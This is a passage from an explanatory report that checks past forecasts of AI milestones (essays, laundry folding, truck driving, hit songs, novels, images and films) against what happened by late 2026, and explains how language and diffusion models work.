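- For the song, the machine had to produce a complete audio file "good enough to reach the US Top 40".
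- For the best-seller, it had to write a novel or short story "good enough to make it to" the *New York Times* list.

All four questions ask what is feasible, not what people use. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year, if the laboratory chose to.

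### The later surveys

In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 replies, a response rate of 20 percent, and used 296 of them for the forecasts (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, repeated the 2016 questions, with few changes, in mid-2022 and October 2023. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and the 2023 survey had 2,778, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

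AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it more than 18 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the response rate as 10 percent, about half that of 2016. The leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers.

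The table also includes two milestones with clearer tests. The laundry milestone required a machine to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee. The imitation song milestone required it to produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

| Milestone | Even-odds date (year of survey) | Position in late 2026 |
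|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | Early 2022 (2016); by 2033 (2023) | First date missed |
| High-school history essay | 2026 (2016) | Met by early 2023 |
| Truck driver's job | 2027 (2016) | Not yet due; nearly all heavy trucks have drivers |
| Imitation of an artist's new song | Early 2027 (2016); by 2028 (2023) | Not yet due |
| Top 40 song | Late 2027 (2016); earlier (2019) | Not yet due |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 2049 (2016); 2034 (2019); by 2033 (2023) | Not yet due; hard to score |

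The entries marked "by" give the latest possible date. In 2023, for example, respondents put only six of 39 tasks more than ten years away. Writing a best-seller was not one of the six, so they expected it within ten years.

The best-seller date moved a long way before ChatGPT existed. How far depends on the starting point, because Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 date as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give it as 2049. The difference probably comes from how they combined the answers. Zhang and colleagues took the median shape and the median scale across everyone's answers and drew a single curve from the two. In the example of three people, this would give exactly the middle person's 10 years. With only 27 answers for the best-seller, the choice of method seems to have moved the date by a decade.

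Even on the smaller count, researchers in 2019 expected the novel 15 years sooner than those in 2016 had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the researchers surveyed may have been reacting to language models built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. But forecasts for AI in general hardly changed. The 2019 sample put human-level AI at 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 answers under the same method. Among 49 people who took part both times, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

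### Essays before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and pupils were soon handing in essays it had written. In March 2023 the company reported that its next model, GPT-4, had earned the top mark on the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays and which American high-school students take for college credit. OpenAI ran that test itself, but an ordinary class essay is easier, so early 2023 is a reasonable date for the milestone. The 2016 forecast of 2026 was therefore about three years too late.

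A language model's essays would usually pass the plagiarism detectors of 2016, because those looked for passages copied from existing documents and a language model mostly writes new sentences. Schools now use software to detect machine-written text, and a critic could object that an essay it flags hasn't passed. But detecting machine authorship is a different test, which the question doesn't include.

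The researchers surveyed in mid-2022 had much better evidence than those surveyed in 2016, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had been writing passable prose for two years. Their combined forecast still put the essay in the future, though ChatGPT came out only months later. By the survey's definition, the essay was probably already feasible, because a leading laboratory needed less than a year to produce a system that could write one.

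That alone is weak evidence that the respondents were too pessimistic, because the gamma curve would have put the date after the survey whatever they thought. Their later revisions are better evidence. Between 2016 and mid-2022, the date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047. Researchers who had expected systems like these by 2023 would have had little reason to change their forecasts.

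Grace and colleagues checked whether the change came partly from expanding the survey from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023, and found that the extra venues made no notable difference.

The forecast dates for specific tasks moved much less than the date for the general milestone, which moved thirteen years earlier. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average date moved one year earlier. One reason may be that many of these tasks were already expected within a few years, so their dates couldn't have moved thirteen years earlier.

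Some researchers still expected creative work to be among the last to be automated after ChatGPT came out. When the 2023 survey asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, 39 people named one in arts, design, entertainment, sport or media, and 91 named one in computing or mathematics, which is close to their own work. Researchers may see more of the difficulties in jobs they know well, but that would not explain their late date for novels, which few of them write.

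### Trucks and laundry

Researchers were more cautious about driving than the car companies. They gave their 2027 date for truck driving shortly before Ford set its 2021 date for a driverless car. The forecasts are for different vehicles, but the six-year gap is large and fits the idea that companies had reasons to name early dates that academics did not share.

The researchers also agreed unusually closely about when AI would be able to drive trucks. Respondents who had studied in North America put human-level AI 74 years away, while those who had studied in Asia put it 30 years away. For truck driving, the two groups' estimates were 10.6 and 10.2 years, and the estimate from those who had studied in Europe was 13.2. The groups may have agreed because they understood the problem, or because they had all read the same news about driverless cars.

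The truck forecast will be hard to score even after 2027. In May 2025, the American driverless-truck company Aurora announced that it had begun hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, although the software kept driving. Driving a fixed route between two cities is also only part of the job. Truck drivers secure loads, refuel, deal with breakdowns and back into awkward loading bays.

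The question was about feasibility, so the forecast is not proved wrong just because people still drive nearly all heavy trucks. But the machines must be cheaper than people as well as better, and the later surveys' definition of an automatable occupation also requires them to work unaided. If control-room staff advise the truck, "unaided" is open to the same dispute that Brooks faced over "driverless".

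A company could settle most of this question by running driverless trucks on many routes for a year and publishing accident rates and costs lower than those of ordinary haulage. If nobody can do that by the end of 2027, the researchers' date will have been too early. But they gave only even odds of meeting it, so a short delay would be weak evidence against their forecast.

Laundry is a better test of their judgement about physical work because its date has passed. The 30 people who answered that question in 2016 expected a machine to match a shop employee by early 2022. In late 2023, respondents still expected this to be years or more away from the present, and Grace and colleagues listed it among the tasks that would imply substantial progress in robotics. The 2016 forecast was therefore at least a year and a half too early, while the same group's essay forecast was about three years too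 late. These errors are consistent with researchers having overrated machines at physical work and underrated them at writing, but the comparison rests on only one milestone of each kind.

### Why the best-seller is hard to score

A book's place on the *New York Times* best-seller list depends on how many copies it sells. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a detective novel under the name Robert Galbraith. It sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and then the same text became a best-seller. Many good novels never make the list because their authors are unknown or their publishers spend little on advertising.

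A machine could therefore write well enough and still fail the test, particularly if readers avoid books by machines, or pass with a bad novel that people buy out of curiosity. An author who used a language model for most of a successful book might not tell anyone, and then no one else would know the milestone had been reached. If the author did tell, people would argue about how much a person can rewrite before the book no longer counts as the machine's.

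The words "good enough" suggest that a machine-written book has to meet a standard of quality but doesn't have to appear on the list. Under that reading, the book doesn't need to sell, but nobody is designated to judge whether it passes. Studies in which readers compare human and machine prose blind measure quality more directly, but none of them is the test respondents were asked about.

This also affects how to interpret the 2049 date. If respondents expected readers to refuse machine-written novels, the date was partly a forecast about publishing, and good machine prose in the 2020s would not show that they were wrong. The song questions give a rough check. The Top 40 question, unlike the imitation question, depends on the market, yet respondents put the two only about half a year apart, at 11.4 and 10.8 years. If the market added so little for songs, it probably did not add decades for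 novels. Most of the 33 years must then have come from doubts about whether a machine could write a good enough story or sustain one for the length of a book.

### How the wording of the questions moved the dates

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same question about every occupation.

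| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates for tasks and occupations are so far apart, but they suggest several reasons. Only people who got the task question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for four specific jobs and named a job they thought would be among the last that machines could do, which may have made them think harder about difficult cases. They may also have estimated when employers would replace people, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility.

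The dates also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, with people who supplied years giving dates 57 percent nearer than people who supplied probabilities. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

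A single headline year doesn't show how widely the forecasts are spread. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead. When the answers about tasks and occupations were pooled, respondents thought there was a 20 percent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

The question format may have affected the essay forecast too. The 2016 team saw this effect in all its questions about dates, but did not publish each milestone's dates separately by format. Suppose the two formats differed by a factor of two for the essay, as they did for the all-tasks question in 2023. The combined forecast of 9.6 years would then be roughly the average of 6.4 years (late 2022) and 12.8 years (early 2029). The people who supplied years would have predicted ChatGPT almost to the month, and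 the others would have been about six years too late. Since the wording alone might produce an error of three years, an error of that size is weak evidence of a blind spot about writing.

Grace and colleagues summarise the truck date as the date for "driving a truck", but they asked about the occupation of truck driver, and questions about occupations seem to draw later answers than questions about tasks. The researchers surveyed would probably have given an earlier date for the driving alone. They may therefore have seemed more cautious than Ford partly because of how the question was framed, and their expectations for driving itself may have been closer to those of the companies.

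## Forecasts of computer-composed music, 1958 to 2026

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected critics to admire computer music by the late 1960s, which was at least thirty years too early. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was too pessimistic about computer music, and a program that recombined fragments of Bach and Chopin later changed his mind. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that a machine could produce a Top 40 song by late 2027.

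### Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast

Simon presented the forecast at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It appeared in print the following January, in Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They made four predictions, all for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
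- A computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

They based these dates on recent developments and the speed of research. They had written a program that proved theorems in logic, but their evidence about music was weaker. In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon mentions that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, had composed music using, he believed, the counterpoint of Palestrina. The forecast about what critics would accept drew on the opinion of one unnamed listener, "a competent judge" who had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

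The music was probably the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet that Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson programmed the ILLIAC to write. BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* explains that the program generated notes with Markov chains, in which the chance of each note depends on what came just before it. The program then tested the notes against rules of classical harmony and counterpoint and kept only those that passed. But nothing in it favoured a good tune over a dull one that also followed the rules. Faster computers would not solve that problem, and critics were unlikely to admire the results until somebody did.

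By 1956, two engineers, Martin Klein and Douglas Bolitho, had programmed a Datatron computer to produce thousands of pop melodies an hour, according to New Music USA's *Automation Divine*. Klein said he wanted only to match the poor-quality popular music that people were already writing. A human lyricist wrote words for one of the melodies, which became the song "Push-Button Bertha".

Evidence that composing was harder than it looked soon came from Simon and Newell's own institution, where Walter Reitman and Marta Sánchez recorded a composer thinking aloud while writing a fugue at the piano. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) reports Reitman's view that this work exposed the limits of the General Problem Solver, a program which Simon and Newell hoped would solve many kinds of problems. The program needed a clear description of the goal before it started, whereas a composer may begin with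 little more than the intention to write a fugue and decide along the way what would count as a good one.

Critics had not accepted any computer's music in this sense by the end of 1967, so the forecast was too optimistic. Two of the others came true roughly thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, although people had posed the problem. Most psychologists still do not write their theories as programs. How far off the music forecast was depends on how one judges David Cope's work.

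### Hofstadter's condition

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that a computer program would eventually write beautiful music, but not soon. He thought music was a language of emotions, so a program would need emotions as complex as ours before it could write anything beautiful. It would have to find its own way through the world and know from experience what loneliness or longing is like. He expected programs to imitate earlier composers, but only superficially, because he thought rules of musical grammar left out much of what makes music expressive.

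"Not soon" is too vague to give an error in years. But Hofstadter also said that a program would need feelings and a life of its own to write beautiful music, which is easier to test. If a program without them wrote beautiful music, he would be wrong, whatever the year. In the same book, he similarly predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, but Deep Blue played only chess.

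### Cope's program and the 1997 vote

Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had little success at first. He told *The Times* that his early work was "a bad programme that would create bad music" (quoted in *Computer composer secures record deal*). The mature version, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI), took a composer's works and produced new ones in the same style. Hutson (2003) considers whether this counts as creativity in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*.

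Cope gave the program a set of similar pieces, such as Bach chorales or Chopin mazurkas. It cut them into short fragments and recorded how each one led to the next. It also looked for patterns that recurred across pieces, which Cope called signatures, and kept them intact because they help to make a composer recognisable. It labelled each fragment by its role in building or releasing tension. It then joined fragments from different pieces where the recorded transitions allowed, and ordered them so that tension rose and fell plausibly.

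Cope's use of fragments avoided the difficulty that had limited the *Illiac Suite*. He did not have to write down what makes a Bach chorale good, because the fragments already contained Bach's choices. Frey and Osborne knew of EMI in 2013 but overlooked this approach.

In 1997 a pianist played three pieces in Bach's style to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, one by the computer program EMI, and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience voted on which was which, and took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's.

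This was a striking result but a very small test. An audience guessing at random would pick EMI's piece as Bach's a third of the time. Cope could also choose which of the program's many pieces to put forward. The vote shows that at least one EMI piece could pass for Bach in a concert hall, but not how often EMI wrote pieces that good.

EMI's mazurkas, which Hofstadter could play at the piano, troubled him more. In an essay for Cope's book *Virtual Music* (2001), he admitted that some of EMI's music had affected him, although the program had no experience of life. He worried that this meant Chopin, or music, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. He took some comfort in knowing that EMI had no style of its own and depended on the styles of composers who had lived and felt. This reservation is fair, and close to the one Frey and Osborne made in 2023 about mixing Mozart with Schubert.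 But in 1979 he had expected imitations to be shallow, and he no longer thought they were.

Cope's program also reopened the question of whether the 1958 forecast had come true. Sullivan (1997) connected the two in *Music*, a mailing-list post sent almost exactly forty years after Simon's address. If listeners who are moved by a piece count as critics, the forecast came true about thirty years late.

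Professional critics were harder to please. When the BBC asked Lebrecht (2009) to analyse ten samples from Emily Howell, Cope's later program, he called them pastiches of Rachmaninov, Schumann, Debussy and others, without an original phrase. He knew that a program had written them, which may have made him harsher than the Oregon audience. However, critics normally know whose music they are reviewing, and the forecast was about what critics would accept. By that standard, the forecast was already 42 years late in 2009.

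### Whole songs from a written description

EMI wrote notes for people to play. By spring 2024, two companies, Suno and Udio, let anyone type a description and receive a finished recording with singing and instruments. Suno's users now generate 7 million songs a day, according to a company pitch deck reported by *Billboard*, the US music trade magazine, and cited in Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026).

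Far fewer people listen to these songs than the number of uploads suggests. The streaming service Deezer estimated in 2026 that 44 percent of the tracks uploaded to it were AI-generated. Thubron reports in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one* that in June 2025 Deezer had put AI-generated music at 0.5 percent of streams and said that seven in ten of those streams were fraudulent. Real listening to AI-generated music therefore made up about 0.15 percent of all streams, though that share has probably grown since.

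In November 2025 Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos published a blind test of about 9,000 people in eight countries, in which 97 percent could not distinguish AI-generated tracks from human ones. That figure exaggerates the result. According to reports at the time, each listener had to label three tracks, and one mistake was enough to fail. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would fail 88 percent of the time. The higher failure rate in the test suggests that listeners did slightly worse than guessing, perhaps because they tended to assume a singer was human.

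The test also doesn't show whether AI has reached the survey's other music milestone, imitating a particular artist. Deezer and Ipsos tested the general public, not experienced listeners, and did not ask whose style a track resembled. Failing to spot an AI song also doesn't mean that a listener would choose to hear it again, which is closer to what a chart measures.

### What the chart entries measure

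"Walk My Walk", an AI-generated song by Breaking Rust, an act with no known singer, topped *Billboard*'s ranking of country downloads (TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*). In November 2025 several news outlets announced that it had topped the American charts. Few people still buy downloads. About a thousand sales are enough to appear on the country downloads chart, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

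The iTunes chart has a similar weakness, because it counts only purchases from a single shop. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reports that a song reached number one there in April. *Billboard*'s main chart, the Hot 100, is much harder to enter because it combines streaming, radio audience and sales across all genres, as Exame's *Qual a música mais ouvida da semana?* (2026) explains.

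| Song and act | Best reported position | What the chart covers | Known human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust, 2025 | 1, Country Digital Song Sales | US downloads in one genre | Unclear |
| "Let Go, Let God", Xania Monet, 2025 | 21, Hot Gospel Songs | One genre in the US | Lyrics |
| "Celebrate Me", IngaRose, 2026 | 1, iTunes, US and global | Purchases from one shop | Unclear |
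| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin, 2026 | 58, Hot 100 | All genres in the US | Disputed |
| "Have You Become the Adult You Dreamed of?", Meomuru, 2026 | 2, Genie Music and YouTube Music in South Korea | All genres, each on one streaming service | Lyrics, concept and direction |

The Korean song is the clearest popular success. The Korea Times' *AI-assisted songs storm Korean music charts* (2026) describes a rock ballad that came out in June and spread by word of mouth. By mid-October it ranked second on Genie Music and YouTube Music and third on Melon, all major streaming services. Many listeners learned only later that Suno had generated the voice. The song was not entirely machine-made, since Meomuru wrote the lyrics and directed the production.

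Nobody outside the production knows how much of the song "Rubberz" AI generated. Fenix Flexin, an established Los Angeles rapper, released it in June 2026 and at first denied using AI. The producer Medasin then showed that a song generator called Treblo could easily reproduce the song's vocal style, and that a snippet of the song had Treblo's former name in its filename. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that Treblo's own detection tool rated the track "very likely" to be Treblo's work.

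Treblo claims that the tool wrongly flags fewer than one song in 10,000. If that is right and the tool detects most of Treblo's songs, a flag would be correct about 99 percent of the time even if only one in a hundred of the songs tested came from Treblo. Treblo benefits from being linked to a hit, but Medasin's evidence supports the same conclusion. The rapper later conceded that AI was involved but said it was not used in the recording process (Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI*).

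Treblo therefore very likely generated much of the audio, but it may not have produced the complete song. Someone may have written the lyrics, generated hundreds of versions, or edited the best one. Musicians who spoke to POW for *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) all believed that Fenix Flexin had used AI, but disagreed about how much.

### Whether a machine has met the Top 40 milestone

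Grace and colleagues asked about a complete recording good enough for the "US Top 40", which most naturally means the top forty places on the Hot 100. No AI-generated song appears to have reached them by early December 2026. "Rubberz" peaked 18 places short, and the AI-generated songs that reached number one did so on charts where a small number of buyers can change the rankings.

A defender of AI could reply that the question is whether a song is good enough, not whether it has charted. The survey also counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it with a year of work. Treblo is not a leading laboratory, yet its software seems to have produced most of a song that reached number 58. With more money and better promotion, climbing another 18 places may not be much harder.

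That is a good reason to expect success soon, but not enough to score the milestone as met. "Rubberz" had a known rapper's name on it, and the same recording from an unknown machine act might have sold far less. The rapper's fame and any human editing could each account for part of its success, so its chart position doesn't cleanly measure what the machine can do. Examiners could apply an existing grading standard directly to the machine's school essay, but the only agreed standard for songs is the chart.

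The milestone is therefore still unmet, and the 2016 forecast remains open until late 2027. If a complete song generated by a machine enters the Top 40 before then, the researchers will have been too pessimistic by less than a year, compared with three years for essays. So far, their forecast for music has been more accurate than Simon and Newell's or Hofstadter's.

New chart rules could prevent the charts from showing clearly whether a machine-made song can become a hit. In July 2026 the three major record companies and several independents proposed that charts admit only songs that are "substantially human made". The industry body IFPI applied this rule to the charts it manages, according to *IFPI rolls out labels’ AI chart-eligibility rules across its global network* in Music Business Worldwide. ARIA (2026), which runs Australia's charts, excluded wholly AI-generated tracks from the end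 of August. *Billboard* still admits them and plans to label them, according to Stereogum. If *Billboard* adopted the record companies' rule, a fully machine-made song could no longer enter the Hot 100, however many people listened to it.

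## Forecasts about generated text, images and film after 2020

Simon and Newell based their forecast about music on one early experiment. From 2020, people forecasting generated text and pictures could look at working systems, and by the end of 2022 anyone could try one. Forecasters still disagreed about how fast the systems would improve. One sceptic thought that getting the details of a picture right might take human-level AI, but a program passed the agreed test in under three years. The EU's police agency repeated an estimate that 90 percent of online content might be synthetic by 2026. That estimate was far too high for web pages.

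### How a language model writes

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "The whalers sold the oil for use in", it might give "lamps" a probability of 0.4 and "Tuesday" almost none. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

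In training, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.9 if p was 0.4, and 4.6 if p was 0.01. A program then adjusts all the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens. To write, the model picks a token at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

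The program behind the *Illiac Suite* also chose each note based on earlier ones, but it used only the most recent. A modern model can draw on thousands of earlier words, and almost anything it learns about a text helps it predict the next word. For example, a model that has learned which words rhyme can more easily guess the last word of a couplet. Developers then train the model further on people's rankings of its answers. This teaches it what readers value without anyone writing those values down, a step Frey and Osborne had thought necessary.

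In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured a language model's average penalty for poor next-word predictions. The penalty fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, provided the model and the data grew too. Ten times the computation cuts the penalty by about 11 percent, and a million times halves it. The Californian investment firm Sequoia Capital estimates in its essay *Generative AI* that the computation used in training grew about a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. Forecasters could extrapolate the penalty from Kaplan's smooth curve, but not the year in which a model would write a good essay.

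### How a diffusion model draws

Most of the image generators that reached the public in 2022 were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Training starts with a real picture and its caption. A program mixes in random static:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is unchanged when a is 1, and only noise remains when a is close to 0. The network takes the noisy picture, the caption and the amount of noise as input, and estimates which part of the picture is noise. Its penalty is the squared difference between its estimate and the noise the program added.

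To make a new image, the program starts with random noise and a user's description. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the process repeats, often dozens of times. Early rounds set the broad layout, and later ones fill in the detail. In each round, the program can also get a second estimate without the description and exaggerate the difference between the two, which makes the picture match the description more closely.

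The program can train on any captioned picture on the web, and can use each one many times by adding different noise. More pictures also fill gaps in the training data. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) reports, for example, that people in early deepfakes (synthetic recordings of real people) never blinked, because photographs seldom show people with their eyes shut. Developers fixed this by adding videos of people blinking. Extra computation allows larger networks. Google researchers found in 2022 that enlarging the part of their Imagen system that processes the description improved the pictures more than enlarging the part that generates them.

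### From adversarial networks to ChatGPT

Before diffusion, the leading method for generating images was the generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. One makes pictures, and the other classifies pictures as real or generated. The method could produce convincing faces, but training was unstable and results were worse when the subjects varied widely.

| Date | Event |
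|---|---|
| 2014 | Ian Goodfellow and colleagues propose adversarial networks |
| 2015 | Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley publish the first diffusion model |
| 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer |
| June 2020 | OpenAI offers GPT-3 to selected developers; Berkeley researchers show that diffusion can match adversarial networks |
| January 2021 | OpenAI shows DALL·E, which draws from descriptions, but does not release it |
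| April 2022 | OpenAI opens DALL·E 2 to invited users |
| July 2022 | Midjourney opens its image generator to the public |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion for anyone to download |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Generative models were capable well before they were widely deployed. Sequoia Capital attributed the delay to models being expensive, hard to run and closed to most users. Stable Diffusion removed much of that obstacle for images because it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image, which let it run on a good home computer.

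### A bet on pictures that follow instructions

In June 2022 DALL·E 2 could imitate many styles but muddled the details of a request. For example, it could not put a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. The blogger Scott Alexander thought a slightly better language model would solve most of this, and expected such problems to disappear after "a few months of future research", as he recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. In a reply reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, a commenter called Vitor said that truly solving the problem looked "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor also reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters (GPT-3 had 175 billion) by about 2022.

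They bet $100 on how well image models would perform in June 2025. Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, lists the five test prompts, one of which asks for an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. DALL·E 2 failed all five. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, a model produced at least one perfectly correct image in ten attempts.

Alexander prematurely claimed victory within three months. About two and a half years after the bet, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that Google's latest model passed four of the five prompts with only four attempts at each. Alexander claimed victory again in July 2025. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, accepted that Alexander had a strong case under the terms of the bet but, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, disputed the suggestion that AI had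 mastered building a picture from its parts.

Vitor was too pessimistic about the test he agreed to. Alexander won, but his "few months" was about two years too optimistic. Marcus's objection is fair, since five fixed prompts cover very few of the things a person might ask for, and Alexander acknowledged that models still struggled with very complex prompts.

### Sequoia Capital's chart

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Sequoia published a chart of what generative models would be able to do and when. It put question marks after the future years, and the essay warned that "2025 and beyond is just a guess". These are the entries for 2025 and 2030, with a score for those already due:

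| Field | By 2025 | By 2030 | Score for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Final drafts better than the average person's | Final drafts better than professional writers' | About right for short pieces |
| Code | A draft product from a description | A finished product, better than full-time developers' | Right |
| Images | Final drafts in product design and architecture | Final drafts better than professional artists' and designers' | Partly right |
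| Video and 3D | Second drafts | Films and games that are personalised dreams | Too vague to score |

The score for images is only "partly right" because a picture of a building is not a finished design. An architect's final drawings must agree with each other and give dimensions a builder can use. Blind tests of short pieces support a better score for the text entry, but the chart included no test for judging any of its entries.

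Sequoia's essay said the firm had already made a number of investments in the field, and it ended by inviting founders to get in touch. The firm had a similar incentive to the carmakers, yet its forecasts for 2025 were reasonable. One difference is that Sequoia was extrapolating three years ahead from products people already used, while carmakers were promising a service that none of them had yet run.

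The 2030 entries may be harder to score. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises them as an expectation that AI for code, language and images will largely replace human labour or comprehensively complement it, and almost any outcome short of failure would fit the second option. The forecasts about film are also inconsistent, because the chart has personalised films by 2030 while the essay puts going from text to a Pixar film among things to imagine "multiple decades out".

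According to The Decoder, Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, expected systems to generate content in real time, at 30 frames per second, in as little as two years, and games consoles to generate whole worlds in ten. In August 2024 Google researchers showed a model that generated the 1993 game *Doom* at about 20 frames per second as someone played it. This was close to his first forecast, although the model generated only one old game and ran at a lower frame rate.

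### The claim that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic

Europol wrote in 2022 that experts estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content might be synthetically generated by 2026. Its footnote cites one source, *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse* (2020) by the political commentator Nina Schick, and gives no page number or calculation. In January 2023 Schick told Yahoo Finance that the share might reach 90 percent by 2025. Norwegian fact-checkers rated Europol's version "not verifiable" in May 2024, according to CIMPLE Explorer (2024), a database of fact-checks.

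The forecast is hard to judge partly because Europol counted media that AI had generated "or manipulated", which could include any photograph that a phone's software has sharpened. The forecast might be true on that reading, but this would be little evidence that machines were replacing human authors, which is what people usually took the forecast to mean.

Researchers have since measured how much online text is AI-generated. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages collected in July 2026. It found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of the pages, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a study by Graphite, a search marketing firm, of 65,000 articles and lists published between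 January 2020 and May 2025. In that sample, AI-generated articles briefly outnumbered human-written ones in November 2024, and the two were roughly equal afterwards.

| Unit | Machine-made share | Forecast minus outcome |
|---|---|---|
| English web pages online, July 2026 | 10% | +80 points |
| Those published since ChatGPT | Over a third | About +55 points |
| New articles, early 2025 | About half | About +40 points |
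| Chinese microdramas, first quarter of 2026 | Over 95% | About −5 points |

Detection errors don't change this estimate much. Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of the AI-written articles Graphite generated to test it. If it flagged exactly half of new articles, the true share would be about 48 percent. The detector might miss more when people edit the text or use a different model, but it would have to miss a large share of AI-written articles for the true figure to be near 90 percent.

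The forecast failed most clearly as a claim about everything online, because old pages stay online. For 90 percent of pages to be machine-made, they would have to outnumber pages written by people nine to one. The two studies don't cover video, which Schick and Europol may have mainly had in mind, since both were writing about deepfakes.

Video is the exception in the table. Microdramas are serials with very short episodes that people watch on their phones. Ganglani (2026), in *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, reports, citing the business magazine *Caixin*, that over 95 percent of more than 120,000 microdramas were AI-generated, up from close to zero a year earlier. A forecast of 90 percent for this genre would have been slightly too low. The cost of making a microdrama had fallen to as little as $3,000.

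The volume of AI-generated articles is also a poor guide to what people read. Graphite found that humans had written 86 percent of the articles in Google's search results, and that the AI-generated ones tended to rank lower.

### Forecasts of AI feature films

In April 2023 Joe Russo, who co-directed two *Avengers* films, said that AI would be able to generate films within two years (Porzio, 2023). Futurism quotes him describing a viewer who comes home and asks a streaming service for a film starring photorealistic versions of themselves and Marilyn Monroe.

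That November Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former head of DreamWorks Animation, said that a world-class animated film used to take 500 artists five years, and that he did not think it would take 10 percent of that labour "three years from now" (Cartoon Brew's *AI Will Cut Animation Labor And Production Time By 90%*). The Peninsula's *AI will cut cost of animated films by 90%, Jeff Katzenberg says* (2023) dates the remark to 9 November, so his forecast was for November 2026.

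By then film-makers had released several features whose images all came from AI, and more than one claimed to be the first.

| Film | Release | Reported work | Reported cost |
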